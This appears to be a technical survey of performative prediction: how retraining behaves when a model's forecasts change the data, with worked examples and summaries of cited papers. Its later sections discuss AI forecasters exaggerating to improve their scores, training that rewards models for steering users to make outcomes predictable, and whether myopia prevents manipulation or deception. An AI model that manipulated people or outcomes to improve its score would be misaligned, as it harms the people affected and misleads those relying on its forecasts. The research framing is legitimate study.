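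Let φₜ be the angle between the deployed model and the signal after t rounds. It is zero when the predictions are proportional to the signal and 180 degrees when they are exactly reversed. For any positive a and any b of at least 0, Hardt proves that

tan(φₜ/2) ≤ (b/(a + b))ᵗ × tan(φ₀/2)

unless the first model is exactly the reverse of the signal. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.9, the factor is 0.9. A model that starts at 90 degrees is within 39 degrees of the signal after 10 rounds and within about 1 degree after 44, or nearly four years of monthly retraining.

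The bound is the same for a = 1 and b = 9, where ordinary retraining multiplies errors by nine each round. Without rescaling, the predictions would grow without limit and keep the bias of the first model. Their direction would approach that of the first model plus one eighth of the signal.

The theorem does not extend to negative b. Suppose a = 1, b = −2 and the deployed model equals the signal. The refit is (1 − 2) times the signal, so the next model is its exact reverse. The refit after that is (1 + 2) times the signal, which rescaling turns back into the signal. The platform would alternate forever between ranking its best videos first and ranking them last. No other starting model settles either, because no model of length 1 stays unchanged under this update. Adding a penalty would not help, because it only divides each refit by 1 + δ, which the rescaling cancels. If the platform stopped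 rescaling, retraining would converge with a penalty of δ above 1, or with damping at η below 2/3.

### Does retraining find the stable signal?

Hardt concludes that retraining moves towards stable signals even when the model's own influence is much stronger. If a click depends 90% on how the platform ranks an item and 10% on the item's quality, he writes, repeated optimisation will settle on quality. In his equation, this means a = 0.1 and b = 0.9. Since b is below 1, ordinary retraining converges, and its limit is 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1 times the quality, so here it recovers the signal's magnitude as well as its direction. When b is 1 or more, retraining needs a penalty or rescaling to converge, and Hardt claims only that it recovers the signal's direction, and hence the ranking.

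His proofs also assume that the best refit is a weighted sum of the signal and the deployed prediction. This assumption allows some curved responses. For instance, the probability of a click can be any fixed one-to-one function of such a sum, provided that the developer knows the function and trains with a loss built from it. The attendance example doesn't satisfy the assumption because the response rises and then falls.

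Even the ranking can be wrong if feedback is stronger for some items than for others. Suppose the signal contributes 1 for the first of two videos and 0.8 for the second, while b is 0 for the first and 0.5 for the second. Ordinary retraining settles at predictions of 1 and 0.8/(1 − 0.5) = 1.6, which ranks the worse video first. With δ = 1 the predictions are 0.50 and 0.53, still in the wrong order, but with δ = 3 they are 0.25 and 0.23, which is the right order. A large penalty makes the differences in feedback small relative to 1 + δ, so the predictions become nearly proportional to the signal. Hardt acknowledges that under uneven feedback the stable point may not align with the signal and may have the opposite sign for some items.

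Under uneven feedback, rescaling can also do harm where ordinary retraining would have worked. Suppose a is 0.1 and a model's predictions depend partly on a video's quality and partly on how sensational its title is, and the two are unrelated. Let b be 0.5 for quality and 0.9 for titles. Ordinary retraining converges to a weight of 0.2 on quality and zero on titles. Normalised retraining enlarges both weights after every refit, which keeps the title weight from shrinking to zero. Unless the first model ignores titles entirely, the model settles at a weight of 0.25 on quality and 0.97 on titles, about 75 degrees away from the signal. Hardt's convergence theorem for uneven feedback does not cover this case, because it requires the feedback in every other direction to be weaker than a + b for the signal, and here the title feedback is 0.9 while that sum is 0.6.

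## Does keeping old data or old models end the cycle?

In the threshold example, the outcome is 0 after a forecast of 1/2 or more and 1 after a lower one, so ordinary retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever. If the developer instead refits on all the data collected so far, using squared error, each new forecast is the average of all past outcomes. When the first forecast is 1, the next ones are 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2 and 3/7, and the sequence approaches 1/2.

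This limit is not a stable point, since an ordinary refit would move the model from 1/2 to 0. The models stay close to 1/2 because every forecast of 1/2 adds a 0 to the pool and every slightly lower forecast adds a 1. The pool therefore stays balanced, and the best fit to a balanced pool is 1/2.

For a single forecast with squared error, refitting on all data is a form of damping. After t rounds, the newest outcome makes up 1/t of the pool, so the forecast moves 1/t of the way towards it, and the steps shrink without anyone choosing their size. In the travel-time example with b = −1.5, ordinary retraining diverges, but refitting on all data gives forecasts of 0, 10, 2.5, 3.75, 3.91 and 3.95 extra minutes, which approach the stable value of 4.

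Keeping old data slows convergence when feedback is self-fulfilling. In Hardt's equation, refitting on all data after t rounds multiplies the error by 1 − (1 − b)/t. At b = 0.9, ordinary retraining cuts the error to a tenth in 22 rounds, but refitting on all data takes about five billion rounds because the outcomes of the early, inaccurate forecasts stay in the average. If b is above 1, the error still grows, but more slowly than under ordinary retraining. At b = 1.5, it grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, instead of by half every round.

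### Fictitious play and Shapley's cycle

Refitting on all past data resembles fictitious play, a learning rule for games that George Brown proposed in 1951. In every round, each player makes the best reply to the average of the opponent's past moves. The developer likewise chooses the model that best fits the average of past data. The resemblance is inexact because both players in fictitious play respond to the past, while the people in the developer's data respond only to the current model.

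Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the averages of play converge to an equilibrium in games where one player's gain is the other's loss, such as rock-paper-scissors. Lloyd Shapley showed in 1964 that this is not true of all games (Biggar and Papadimitriou, 2026, *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*). In one version of his game, both players choose a number from 1 to 3. The first scores a point for matching the second, and the second scores a point for choosing the number after the first player's, with 1 following 3. The players take turns switching to a better reply, so play cycles through six combinations. A player switches only when the opponent's newer moves outweigh the older ones in the average, which takes longer as the record grows. Each combination lasts about 1.5 times as long as the one before, so the averages keep cycling too.

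Biggar and Papadimitriou prove that a cycle like Shapley's attracts nearby play, whatever the exact payoffs, if every switch away from the cycle would make the player who switches worse off.

With the three fraud detectors, Rock, Paper and Scissors, refitting on all past data makes the cycle slower than under ordinary retraining but doesn't end it. Each detector has a loss of 1/2 on its own data, 0 on data from the detector it beats and 1 on data from the detector that beats it. Suppose a developer starts with Rock and moves on to the next detector whenever two tie. The developer deploys Rock once and Paper twice, then repeats a cycle of three rounds each of Scissors, Rock and Paper forever. Each detector's share of the rounds approaches one third.

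If the loss on a detector's own data is 1/3 instead of 1/2, the detectors stay in use for 1, 3, 7, 14, 28 and 56 rounds, and each run after that lasts twice as long as the one before. Each detector's share then keeps swinging between about 1/7 and 4/7 without settling.

### Combining a few past datasets

A developer can also keep only the most recent datasets. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* studies methods that fit the next model to a weighted combination of past datasets, whose weights add up to 1. Ordinary retraining is the case with all the weight on the latest dataset. Keeping a fixed number of old datasets does not change which points are stable. Once the model has stopped changing, all the datasets in the combination come from the same model, so fitting to them is the same as ordinary retraining.

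Keeping old datasets can help if the feedback is negative, but not if it is positive. With squared error and a linear response, retraining on the average of the last n datasets converges exactly when b is between −n and 1. Two datasets are therefore enough for the travel-time example, but no number is enough if b is above 1.

The paper also claims a wider convergence condition for feedback in general. It builds on the neural network result that ordinary retraining converges if √ε M/γ is below 1, with ε based on the χ² divergence. For the average of the last two datasets, the paper raises this limit to 2/√3, or about 1.155, under some further assumptions. The proof relies on each change in the model being at most (√3/2) × (√ε M/γ) times the larger of the previous two changes.

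This inequality appears to be too strong. Suppose a developer can forecast between 49% and 51% for a yes-or-no event, and a forecast of p leads to a probability of 50% + 1.1 × (p − 50%). With squared error, √ε M/γ is about 1.12, which is within the new limit. If the first forecast is 0.500 percentage points above 50%, the next five are 0.550, 0.578, 0.620, 0.659 and 0.703 points above it. The last change is larger than either of the two before it, which would be impossible if the inequality held. The wider condition therefore seems to need a further assumption.

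The paper's credit-scoring experiment did find a benefit from keeping old data. Using a version of the simulation by Mofakhami and colleagues, the researchers compared training on the latest one, two or four datasets, the latest half, and all of them. They measured how much a model's loss changed when applicants reacted to its deployment, averaged over 500 runs. Using two datasets instead of one nearly halved this change in the early rounds, and the change was still smaller after 50 rounds. Using more datasets helped further, but the latest half did about as well as all of them. Computing time and memory grew in proportion to the number of datasets used.

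The gain from any method in this class is also limited. The paper constructs a problem that meets the conditions of Perdomo and colleagues, but on which no combination of past datasets can shrink the distance to the stable point faster than a constant times (ρ/2)ᵗ. The guaranteed rate for ordinary retraining is ρᵗ. In this problem, each new dataset gives information about only one more parameter, so the later parameters remain unknown however the developer weights the earlier data. At ρ = 0.9, ordinary retraining takes up to 66 rounds to reduce the distance to a thousandth of its starting value. The lower bound, ignoring constants, is about nine rounds. The same limit applies if the developer adds a penalty on the distance from the current model.

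### Stable mixtures

In the threshold example no single model is stable, so no choice of weights on old data can produce one. A developer can instead keep old models and choose among them at random. For a mixture μ, a probability distribution over models, the gap is

gap(μ) = average of L(θ, θ) − minimum over m of the average of L(m, θ)

where both averages are over models θ drawn from μ. The first term is the loss of the mixture when each model faces its own data, and the second is the loss of the best single model on all those data pooled. A mixture is stable if its gap is zero or less, and stable to accuracy τ if its gap is at most τ.

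Randomising over the models in a cycle does not always work. In the threshold example, a mixture that forecasts 0 half the time and 1 the other half has a loss of 1, whereas a constant forecast of 1/2 would have a loss of 1/4 on the same outcomes, so the gap is 3/4. The gap is much smaller if a developer draws with equal probability from the models produced by refitting on all data. It is 0.194 for the first 10 models, 0.025 for the first 100 and 0.003 for the first 1,000.

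A general theorem explains this improvement. In online learning, an algorithm picks a model in each round and then incurs a loss. Its regret is its total loss minus that of the best single model in hindsight. A no-regret algorithm guarantees that the average regret per round tends to zero, even if an opponent chooses each round's loss after seeing the model. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo prove that if a developer deploys the models chosen by any deterministic no-regret algorithm, the uniform mixture over those models is stable to within the average regret. They assume nothing about the distribution map, which may jump or respond arbitrarily strongly to the deployed model.

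If the developer saw the full distribution in every round, the result would follow from the definitions, because the mixture's gap and the average regret would be the same quantity. A population that reacts to each model is an opponent that sees the model before choosing the loss. The regret guarantee covers every such opponent, so it holds however people react.

The rest of the proof deals with random samples. In each round the developer sees one data point, drawn after the choice of model. Whatever happened earlier, the difference between a model's loss on this point and its expected loss averages zero, so these errors (called a martingale difference sequence) do not build up in one direction. The guarantee therefore holds on average over the random draws. For a single run, Farina and Perdomo prove a version that holds with high probability, with an extra error that shrinks roughly like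 1/√T.

### Which losses allow this

Refitting on all data, known in online learning as follow-the-leader, has no regret if the loss is strongly convex and its slope is bounded. The total regret is then at most

G²(log T + 1)/(2γ)

where G is the largest slope and γ the smallest curvature. In the threshold example this is log T + 1, which puts the gap after 100 rounds at no more than 0.056.

If the loss has no curvature, keeping all the data may not help. In the route-planner example, if the first model is θ = 0.5, the newest deployment always outweighs the imbalance that earlier ones left in the pool, so the models still alternate between 1 and −1 forever. Each has a loss of εβ, while an even split would have no loss on the same data. The average regret therefore approaches εβ, not zero.

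Gradient descent with shrinking steps is a no-regret method even for a loss like this. The table shows how fast the gap of the uniform mixture shrinks for a model with d parameters, ignoring constants.

| Loss | Method | Gap after T rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly convex | Refitting on all data, or gradient steps shrinking like 1/t | log T / T |
| Squared or logarithmic loss in regression | Online Newton step | d log T / T |
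| Convex | Gradient steps shrinking like 1/√t | 1/√T |

Regression has its own row because its loss on a single record isn't strongly convex. That loss depends on only one weighted sum of the model's parameters, so changing the parameters without changing the sum leaves the loss the same. The online Newton step uses the slopes of the loss from past rounds to adjust its step in each direction.

Convexity also affects whether a stable mixture exists. For the original three detectors, the uniform mixture is stable. If each detector instead had a loss of 0.8 on its own data, every mixture would also have a loss of 0.8, because fraudsters react to whichever detector is in use. On any pool of the resulting data, the average loss of the three detectors would be (0.8 + 1 + 0)/3 = 0.6, so at least one would have a loss of 0.6 or less. Every mixture would therefore have a gap of at least 0.2, so none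 would be stable.

The theorem does not cover this case because the set of models contains nothing between one detector and another, so it is not convex. A non-convex loss can cause the same problem on a convex set. Farina and Perdomo consider forecasts between 0 and 1 that always come true, with a loss of 1 minus the squared error, which penalises accuracy. They prove that every mixture has a gap of at least 1/4.

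### Finding a stable mixture with few deployments

For convex losses, gradient descent may need about 1/τ² deployments to produce a mixture stable to accuracy τ. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo reduce this to d log(1/τ), ignoring constants and smaller factors.

With one parameter, the method works by bisection. In the threshold example, the developer first deploys 1/2. The outcome is 0, so a lower forecast would have fitted better, and the developer discards the upper half of the range and deploys 1/4. The outcome is then 1, so the next model is 3/8, followed by 7/16, and the range narrows toward the jump at 1/2. The tenth model is about 0.499. If the developer uses this model half the time and the first model, 1/2, the other half, the gap is about 0.0005. Refitting on all data still left a gap of 0.003 after 1,000 rounds.

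With more parameters, the developer uses each deployment to estimate the slope of the loss on the deployed model's own data. The developer discards every model on the uphill side of the deployed one, then deploys a model near the centre of what remains. When the remaining region is small enough, no model can be better than all the deployed ones by more than τ, as judged by the recorded slopes. A theorem about two-player games then guarantees that some weighting of the deployed models is stable to accuracy τ, and the developer can calculate the weights without further deployments.

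The method needs far more data per deployment than gradient descent. For 20 parameters and τ = 0.001, again ignoring constants, it takes about 140 deployments with a million data points each, whereas gradient descent takes a million deployments with one data point each. If the loss is strongly convex, the method needs about a thousand data points per deployment.

No method can use far fewer deployments than this. Farina and Perdomo prove that, when τ is at most a constant divided by d, the worst case requires at least on the order of d log(1/τ) or 1/τ² deployments, whichever is smaller. Their proof uses a standard problem, minimizing an unknown convex function. They construct a distribution map for which each deployment reveals only the function's value and slope at one point. A stable mixture would solve the minimization problem, so finding one takes at least as many deployments as the problem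 requires evaluations.

### From a mixture back to one model

Under weak feedback, a developer can replace the mixture with a single model. Farina and Perdomo prove that if ρ is at most 1, the average of the models' parameters is itself stable to accuracy τ. The mixture has to meet a slightly stricter condition, which measures the possible improvement by the slopes of the loss:

average of slope(θ) · (θ − m) ≤ τ for every model m

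where slope(θ) is the slope at θ on θ's own data, and the average is again over models drawn from the mixture. For a convex loss, this quantity is at least as large as the actual improvement from switching to m. The bisection-like method produces mixtures that satisfy the condition, provided each deployment supplies enough data.

The proof compares two effects of replacing the mixture with its average. The curvature of the loss lowers the gap by an amount proportional to γ, while the change in the data may raise it by an amount proportional to εβ. When ρ = εβ/γ is at most 1, the decrease is at least as large as any increase, so the result holds even at ρ = 1. The number of deployments does not grow as ρ approaches 1.

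In the threshold example the data jump, so the theorem does not apply. The average of the two models found by bisection is slightly below 1/2. Deploying that average would make every outcome 1, so refitting would give 1.

### What the deployed models do

With a stable mixture of models, switching to a single model no longer appears to help, but the developer still has to keep switching between models or assign them to people at random. In the example of patients who fall ill 60% of the time if untreated and 20% if treated, physicians treat those with forecasts of 50% or more. A nearly stable mixture forecasts 50% for a quarter of these patients and just under 50% for the rest. Overall, 50% of the patients then fall ill, as forecast, because (1/4 × 20%) + (3/4 × 60%) = 50%. But neither forecast is accurate for the patients who receive it, and a tiny difference between the forecasts determines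 whether otherwise identical patients get treatment.

The proportions in which the developer deploys the models need not settle either. With the detectors that have a loss of 1/3 on their own data, refitting on all data produces runs of a single detector that keep doubling in length. The total regret stays at 1/3, so the uniform mixture over the first T models has a gap of 1/(3T). After 109 rounds the gap is about 0.003, but the developer has just used Scissors for 56 rounds in a row and will use Rock for the next 112.

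## Is a model that retraining leaves unchanged a good model?

A stable model fits the data it produces at least as well as any other model would. A developer may care more about the performative optimum, the model with the lowest loss when each model is tested on the data it produces. Neither criterion measures what happens to the people affected, which is what they care about.

In the bank-run example from Oesterheld and colleagues, the probability of a run depends on the forecast a newspaper publishes, and these three standards favour different forecasts.

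| Forecast of a run | Actual probability | Squared-error loss | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1% | 0.079 | No |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 | Yes |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 | Yes |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 | Yes |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 | No |

Retraining normally reaches a forecast of either 10% or 90%. The loss is the same at both, but depositors would much prefer 10%, where the bank probably survives. The performative optimum is a forecast of 100%, which overstates the risk but makes a run so likely that the outcome is easy to predict. Depositors would do best with a forecast of about 1%, but that is far too low, and the next refit would change it.

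A useful model can look inaccurate because its predictions help people prevent what it predicted. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gives the example of a system that warns drivers of imminent collisions. If drivers brake in time, the predicted crashes don't happen.

### How far the stable point can be from the optimum

Perdomo and colleagues prove that if the loss is strongly convex, every stable point s is within a certain distance of every performative optimum o:

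‖o − s‖ ≤ 2Kε/γ

Here K is the Lipschitz constant of the loss in the data, meaning the most that the loss on a data point can change when the point moves by one unit. (The paper writes L for this constant, with a subscript.)

The proof compares the two models on the data from s. Since s is the best fit there, strong convexity makes the loss of o higher by at least (γ/2)‖o − s‖². Deploying o moves the data by at most ε‖o − s‖, which can lower its loss by at most Kε‖o − s‖. This reduction must at least make up for the disadvantage, or o would have a higher loss on its own data than s has, and would not be the optimum. Therefore

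(γ/2)‖o − s‖² ≤ Kε‖o − s‖

and dividing by the distance gives the bound. The argument does not need ρ to be below 1, and it allows for several stable points.

The bound can be too loose to be useful. For the coin with ε = 0.2 and θ between 0 and 1/2, K is 1 and γ is 2, so the bound is 0.2. The stable point is 0.25, so the optimum could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.45, which is most of the range. The actual distance between the two is 0.083. Perdomo and colleagues also derive a limit on how much higher the loss is at the stable point than at the optimum. For the coin this limit is 0.44, but no model in the range has a loss above 0.25 on its own data. The true difference is 0.004.

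With squared error and unbounded outcomes, each extra unit of distance between the outcome and the forecast adds more to the loss than the one before, so K is infinite and there is no bound.

### Converging to the worst model

For the coin in general, the loss of a deployed model is

L(θ, θ) = 1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ²

Perdomo and colleagues use this formula to show that the loss can be concave, an upside-down parabola, even when retraining converges. This happens when ε is between 1/2 and 1, since ρ equals ε here.

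Suppose the coin has no bias of its own (μ = 0), ε is 0.8, and θ can range from −1/2 to 1/2. Each refit multiplies θ by 0.8, so retraining approaches the stable point at 0 from any start. There the model forecasts even odds, which are the true odds, but its loss of 0.25 is the highest in the range. At θ = 1/2, the model gives coins marked +1 a probability of 1 of coming up heads. They do so 90% of the time, and the loss is 0.1. Retraining from there would raise the loss to 0.154 after one round and then towards 0.25.

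Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, also warn that stable models can be far from optimal. They identify conditions on the loss and the data shift that make L(θ, θ) convex, and develop algorithms that use this structure to minimise L(θ, θ) directly. These algorithms need less data than general derivative-free methods.

### When a forecast changes the spread of outcomes

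Kabra and Patel (2024), in *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity*, study forecasts that change both the average outcome and its spread. The model is a single number θ, the loss is proportional to the squared error, the mean outcome is s + bθ, and the standard deviation is σ₀ + σθ. If σ is zero, only the mean moves, and the stable point is also the optimum. If σ is positive and b is below 1, they prove that

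loss at the stable point = (1 + σ²/(1 − b)²) × loss at the optimum

For example, suppose a manager forecasts how many weeks a job will take. After a forecast of θ, the job takes 2 + 0.5θ weeks on average, with a standard deviation of 1 + 0.5θ. The stable forecast is 4 weeks, which is right on average, but the standard deviation is then 3 weeks and the mean squared error is 9. The forecast that minimizes the mean squared error is 1 week. The job then takes 2.5 weeks on average with a standard deviation of 1.5, so the mean squared error is 1.5² + 1.5² = 4.5, half as much. If the average were 2 + 0.9θ and the standard deviation were still 1 + 0.5θ, the mean squared error at the stable forecast would be 26 times the minimum.

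Kabra and Patel write that retraining "fails catastrophically" in such cases, which is fair if the aim is a low loss. But the stable forecast is better for a customer who needs to know when the job will be finished, because the optimal forecast is 1.5 weeks too low on average. A customer who only wants the job done quickly would prefer the optimal forecast.

With limited data, sampling error also keeps the model from converging to the stable point. Kabra and Patel show that if only the mean moves and each refit uses N observations, the expected squared distance from that point settles at σ₀²/(N(1 − b²)) per parameter. At b = 0.9 this is about 5.3 times the squared error of an ordinary average of N observations, because each round's sampling error affects the next round's data.

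### What regularisation corrects

To remove the sampling error, Kabra and Patel penalise the squared change from the current model, with a weight that grows in proportion to the number of rounds. For squared error, this penalty is equivalent to damping with shrinking steps, so it leaves the stable point unchanged. Alternatively, the developer can increase the sample size from round to round, and growth as slow as the logarithm of the round number is enough.

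To make retraining converge to the optimum instead of the original stable point, Kabra and Patel penalise the size of θ. In the manager's example, adding 0.75θ² to half the squared error makes refits settle at 1 week. But the right penalty depends on s, b, σ₀ and σ, and a manager who knew all four could calculate the optimum directly. Kabra and Patel acknowledge that the method needs good estimates of them. The penalty also pulls θ towards zero, so retraining can reach the optimum only if it lies between zero and the original stable point, a condition missing from their theorem.

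### Predictions that make themselves true

If the outcome is g(θ) with no randomness, every stable forecast has a squared error of zero and is therefore also a performative optimum, even if the outcome is bad.

Stuart Armstrong, in *Predicting perverse donors* (2019), imagines a donor who has written a cheque for £1 million but first asks the recipient to predict the donation. The donor then gives £1 less than predicted, so the only accurate prediction is zero, and the recipient gets nothing. If the donor instead gave £1 more than predicted, up to £2 million, the only accurate prediction would be £2 million. The amount on the original cheque makes no difference in either case. Retraining would move the prediction to zero or £2 million in steps of £1, even though a prediction of £1 million would have been wrong by only £1.

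Armstrong concedes that real donations are rarely so sensitive to predictions. He thinks large effects are more plausible when a prediction changes people's plans. Suppose a company makes $100,000 a year, and an AI system that its owner trusts predicts a profit of zero. The owner may decide that the business is doomed and close it, which makes the prediction true. A prediction of $10 million might lead the owner to put everything into one risky project, which could also make the prediction true.

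### Forecasters who know their own influence

A strictly proper scoring rule rewards honest forecasts, assuming the forecast does not affect the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956.

Oesterheld and colleagues suppose that an expert, human or AI, knows how the world will react to each forecast and chooses the one with the best expected score. They prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are cases in which exactly one forecast would match the resulting probabilities, but another has a better expected score. With squared error and a yes-or-no event, if raising the forecast by one percentage point raises the event's probability by α points, the expert gains by exaggerating. The forecast's error can be up to α times its distance from 50%. At α = 0.2,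 a forecast close to certainty could be wrong by ten percentage points.

They also simulated forecasts over five possible outcomes, with 948 randomly generated linear reactions. On average, the best-scoring forecast was 0.10 away from the true probabilities, which is equivalent to assigning seven percentage points of probability to the wrong outcome.

For yes-or-no events, some scoring rules can make the error as small as desired if the expert's influence has a known limit, but the reward for accuracy then varies enormously with the probability. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near a probability of 2/3 and a few cents near 1/2. They prove that this variation is unavoidable, and that with three outcomes no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) also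 finds that proper rules can reward manipulation, and constructs a class of rules that avoids this in a model with audits.

### The incentive to make the world predictable

Minimising L(θ, θ) favours models that make their data easier to predict, as the coin and bank-run examples show. This is a safety concern for an AI system that influences many people, because the system could improve its score by changing what people do or want.

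Myopic fitting is meant to remove this incentive, since a refit does not score a model on the data it would produce after deployment. Oesterheld and colleagues add that when several forecasts are stable, retraining does not favour the one with the best score.

Krueger and colleagues tested whether myopic training has this effect. In one test, a model predicts two random numbers that are both zero on average, so the best forecast for each is zero. But if the model's forecast for one exceeds 0.5, the other becomes exactly predictable in the next round. The model can therefore reduce its later errors by making a worse forecast now. In another test, a learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating loses half a point in the current round and gains a full point in the next. Because training counts only the current round, a myopic learner should always defect.

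Ordinary learners passed both tests. The incentive returned when the researchers added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best 20%. Each learner was still myopic, but those that happened to improve their own future data scored better, so the method copied them. Larger populations and more frequent replacement made this more likely.

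Some learners failed even without this selection. In three of five runs, Q-learning, a method that estimates the average reward for each action, continued to cooperate 80–90% of the time. The learner usually repeated its previous move, so its records mostly contained cooperation after cooperation, which gives a reward of 0, and defection after defection, which gives −1/2. The estimates for the two moves could therefore stay close, even though defecting would have given a higher reward in every round.

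Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news service in which showing an article increases users' interest in its topic, and users leave if the top article does not interest them. Population-based training made the predictions more accurate but also made users' interests and the mix of users change faster. The researchers built users' responses into the simulation, so the result does not measure how strong those responses are on real platforms. They also tried moving each learner between copies of the environment so that it would not benefit from its own influence. This largely worked in the two simple tests but not in the news simulation.

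Plain retraining does not select models in this way. But a developer who tries several models on separate groups of users and keeps the one with the lowest loss is comparing values of L(θ, θ), which restores the incentive. For the coin with ε = 0.8, this comparison would favour the exaggerated forecasts at θ = 1/2 and −1/2 over the accurate one at 0.

### Can developers rely on myopia?

One argument for myopia is that developers don't have to anticipate every form of manipulation. If a model gets no credit for influencing people, training doesn't reward any method of doing so. The post *How LLMs are and are not myopic* calls training "consequence-blind" when the data don't depend on the model's actions. It argues that a model that ignores the effects of its outputs has no reason to seek power or deceive people as a means to some other goal.

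The same post warns that a myopic training objective does not guarantee a myopic model, because training can produce a model that pursues some other goal. It adds that consequence-blindness partly fails when earlier models have influenced the training data, as they always do in retraining under feedback.

Even a perfectly myopic model influences people. In the bank-run example, retraining from a forecast of 70% makes a run steadily more likely, although no refit rewards the model for causing one. To avoid such effects, a developer could have the model forecast what would happen if nobody saw its forecast, and train it only on rounds in which the forecast stayed hidden. The forecast could not affect the outcomes used to score it, but it might be badly wrong once published. In the travel-time example with b = −1.5, the model would correctly forecast 10 extra minutes for a trip if nobody saw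 the forecast. If the service published that forecast, the trip would take 5 minutes less than usual.

Sometimes a developer needs to account for the model's effects. Krueger and colleagues cite records in which pneumonia patients with asthma appeared to be at lower risk than others because they had received more aggressive care. A myopic model would fit those records correctly, but a hospital that used its predictions to give asthma patients less care would put them in danger.

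## What changes when the world remembers, drifts or answers to several models?

The theory so far assumes that deploying a given model always produces the same data. This may not hold for a bank's applicants. Those who closed credit cards to satisfy last year's model still have fewer cards when the bank deploys a new one, and some may not hear about the new model for months. Their records also change because of outside events, such as a recession, and in response to other banks' models.

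### A population with memory

Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2022), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, replace the distribution map with a transition map Tr, which takes both the current data distribution d and the deployed model θ:

next distribution = Tr(d; θ)

The original theory is the special case in which Tr ignores d. Kehrenberg and colleagues compare the new version to a Markov decision process, a standard model of sequential decisions. In this comparison, the current distribution is the state and the choice of model is the action.

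A fixed point now has to include the population as well as the model. Brown and colleagues call a distribution d and a model θ a stable pair if deploying θ leaves d unchanged and θ is the best fit to d. At that point people have finished adapting, and refitting returns the same model.

To find out when retraining reaches such a pair, they use one constant ε to limit the influence of both the old data and the model:

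W(Tr(d; θ), Tr(d′; θ′)) ≤ ε W(d, d′) + ε‖θ − θ′‖

If ε is below 1, a population that faces the same model in every round settles on one distribution, wherever it started. If ε is 1 or more, the data may keep alternating even though the bank never changes its model. Brown and colleagues prove that retraining in every round converges to a unique stable pair if

ε(1 + β/γ) < 1

This condition is stricter than εβ/γ < 1, the condition for a population without memory, because memory can make a model's effect build up. A one-unit change in the model moves the data by up to ε in the first round. If the new model stays in place, the data can move by up to a further ε² in the next round, then ε³, and the total can approach ε/(1 − ε). Replacing ε with this long-run sensitivity in the original condition gives the stricter one.

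Brown and colleagues show with an example that the stricter condition is necessary for a general guarantee. The loss is the squared error, every outcome in a round has the same value d, and the next round's value is 1 + εd + εθ. Refitting sets the forecast θ equal to d, so each round of retraining replaces θ with 1 + 2εθ. At ε = 0.4, the distance between successive forecasts shrinks by 20% per round and the forecasts approach 5. At ε = 0.6, that distance grows by 20% per round. Without memory, the outcome would be 1 + 0.6θ and retraining would converge.

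### Retraining every round or waiting

The bank could instead leave each model in place until the data stop changing, then refit. Brown and colleagues prove that this delayed retraining also converges, under a somewhat stricter condition. The number of rounds it needs to come within a distance τ of the stable model grows like log²(1/τ), compared with log(1/τ) for retraining every round. But it can take fewer refits. In the example with ε = 0.4, each refit after a full wait multiplies the error by 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67, so 18 refits reduce it to a thousandth, compared with 31 when retraining every round.

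Waiting can do harm when feedback is self-negating and memory merely slows the response. Suppose that in each round a share κ of the data reflects the new model and the rest stays as it was:

Tr(d; θ) = (1 − κ)d + κD(θ)

For a single forecast with squared error, retraining every round then moves the forecast a fraction κ of the way towards a full refit on D(θ), so the population's slowness has the same effect as damping. In the travel-time example with b = −1.5, the forecasts converge if κ is below 0.8. If the developer instead waited for drivers to adapt fully before retraining, each update would be a full refit, and the swings in the forecasts would grow.

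The theorem does not capture this benefit because it uses one constant for both influences. In a slow population, the new data depend mostly on the old data, so at κ = 0.1 the constant ε is at least 0.9 and the condition fails however weak the feedback is. If ν instead limits the influence of the old data and ε limits only that of the model, a similar argument gives the condition ν + εβ/γ < 1. For the slow population, this reduces to the original condition on D(θ).

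Brown and colleagues also study a population of k equal groups that learn about new models at different speeds. The first group reacts to the current model, the second to the previous one, and so on. They prove that retraining converges if ρ is below 1, whether it happens every round or only after all groups have caught up. For a single forecast with squared error, retraining every round on three such groups is equivalent to averaging the last three datasets in a population without delays. It therefore converges for b between −3 and 1, whereas waiting for all groups to catch up requires b between −1 and 1.

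They tested both schedules with three groups, each starting as a copy of the 18,357 credit records that Perdomo and colleagues used. Waiting needed fewer refits at response strengths of 1 and 25, but retraining every round took fewer rounds in every setting they tried. At both strengths, the models became accurate long before they stopped changing, so a developer who cares only about accuracy may not need to wait for convergence.

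Applicants who learn about a new model late can lose out in the meantime. Over the first ten rounds at strength 25, the fastest group received 2.37% more favourable predictions than the slowest when the model was retrained every round, and 2.09% more when retraining waited. Brown and colleagues had conjectured that waiting would be fairer, but found no clear advantage for either schedule.

All these guarantees assume a fixed transition map, but Brown and colleagues acknowledge that an institution has no clear way to verify that one exists. Farina and Perdomo extend their analysis of stable mixtures without this assumption, allowing the data to depend on past deployments in any way.

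### When the starting population decides the outcome

If there are several stable pairs, the initial population can determine which one retraining reaches. Dong and Ratliff, in *Which Echo Chamber?*, simulate a company that trains a classifier on past applicants to decide whom to hire. Applicants belong to group 0 or group 1, and ability is unrelated to group. If group 1 makes up a share p of the applicants and a share q of those hired, its share of the next applicants is

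p − wq(q − 0.3)(q − 0.5)

limited to the range from 0 to 0.5. The weight w sets how strongly people react to the company's hiring. Group 1's share of applicants falls if its share of hires is below 30%, and rises if that share is between 30% and 50%.

Dong and Ratliff started with p = 0.3 and w = 1, drew 100 applicants per round and updated the classifier by gradient steps. After 300 rounds, the classifier ignored group membership whether it had initially favoured or disfavoured group 1, so an auditor could not have distinguished the two companies by their final classifiers alone. Group 1 was still well represented among the applicants when the classifier had initially favoured it, but its participation had dwindled when the classifier had initially disfavoured it.

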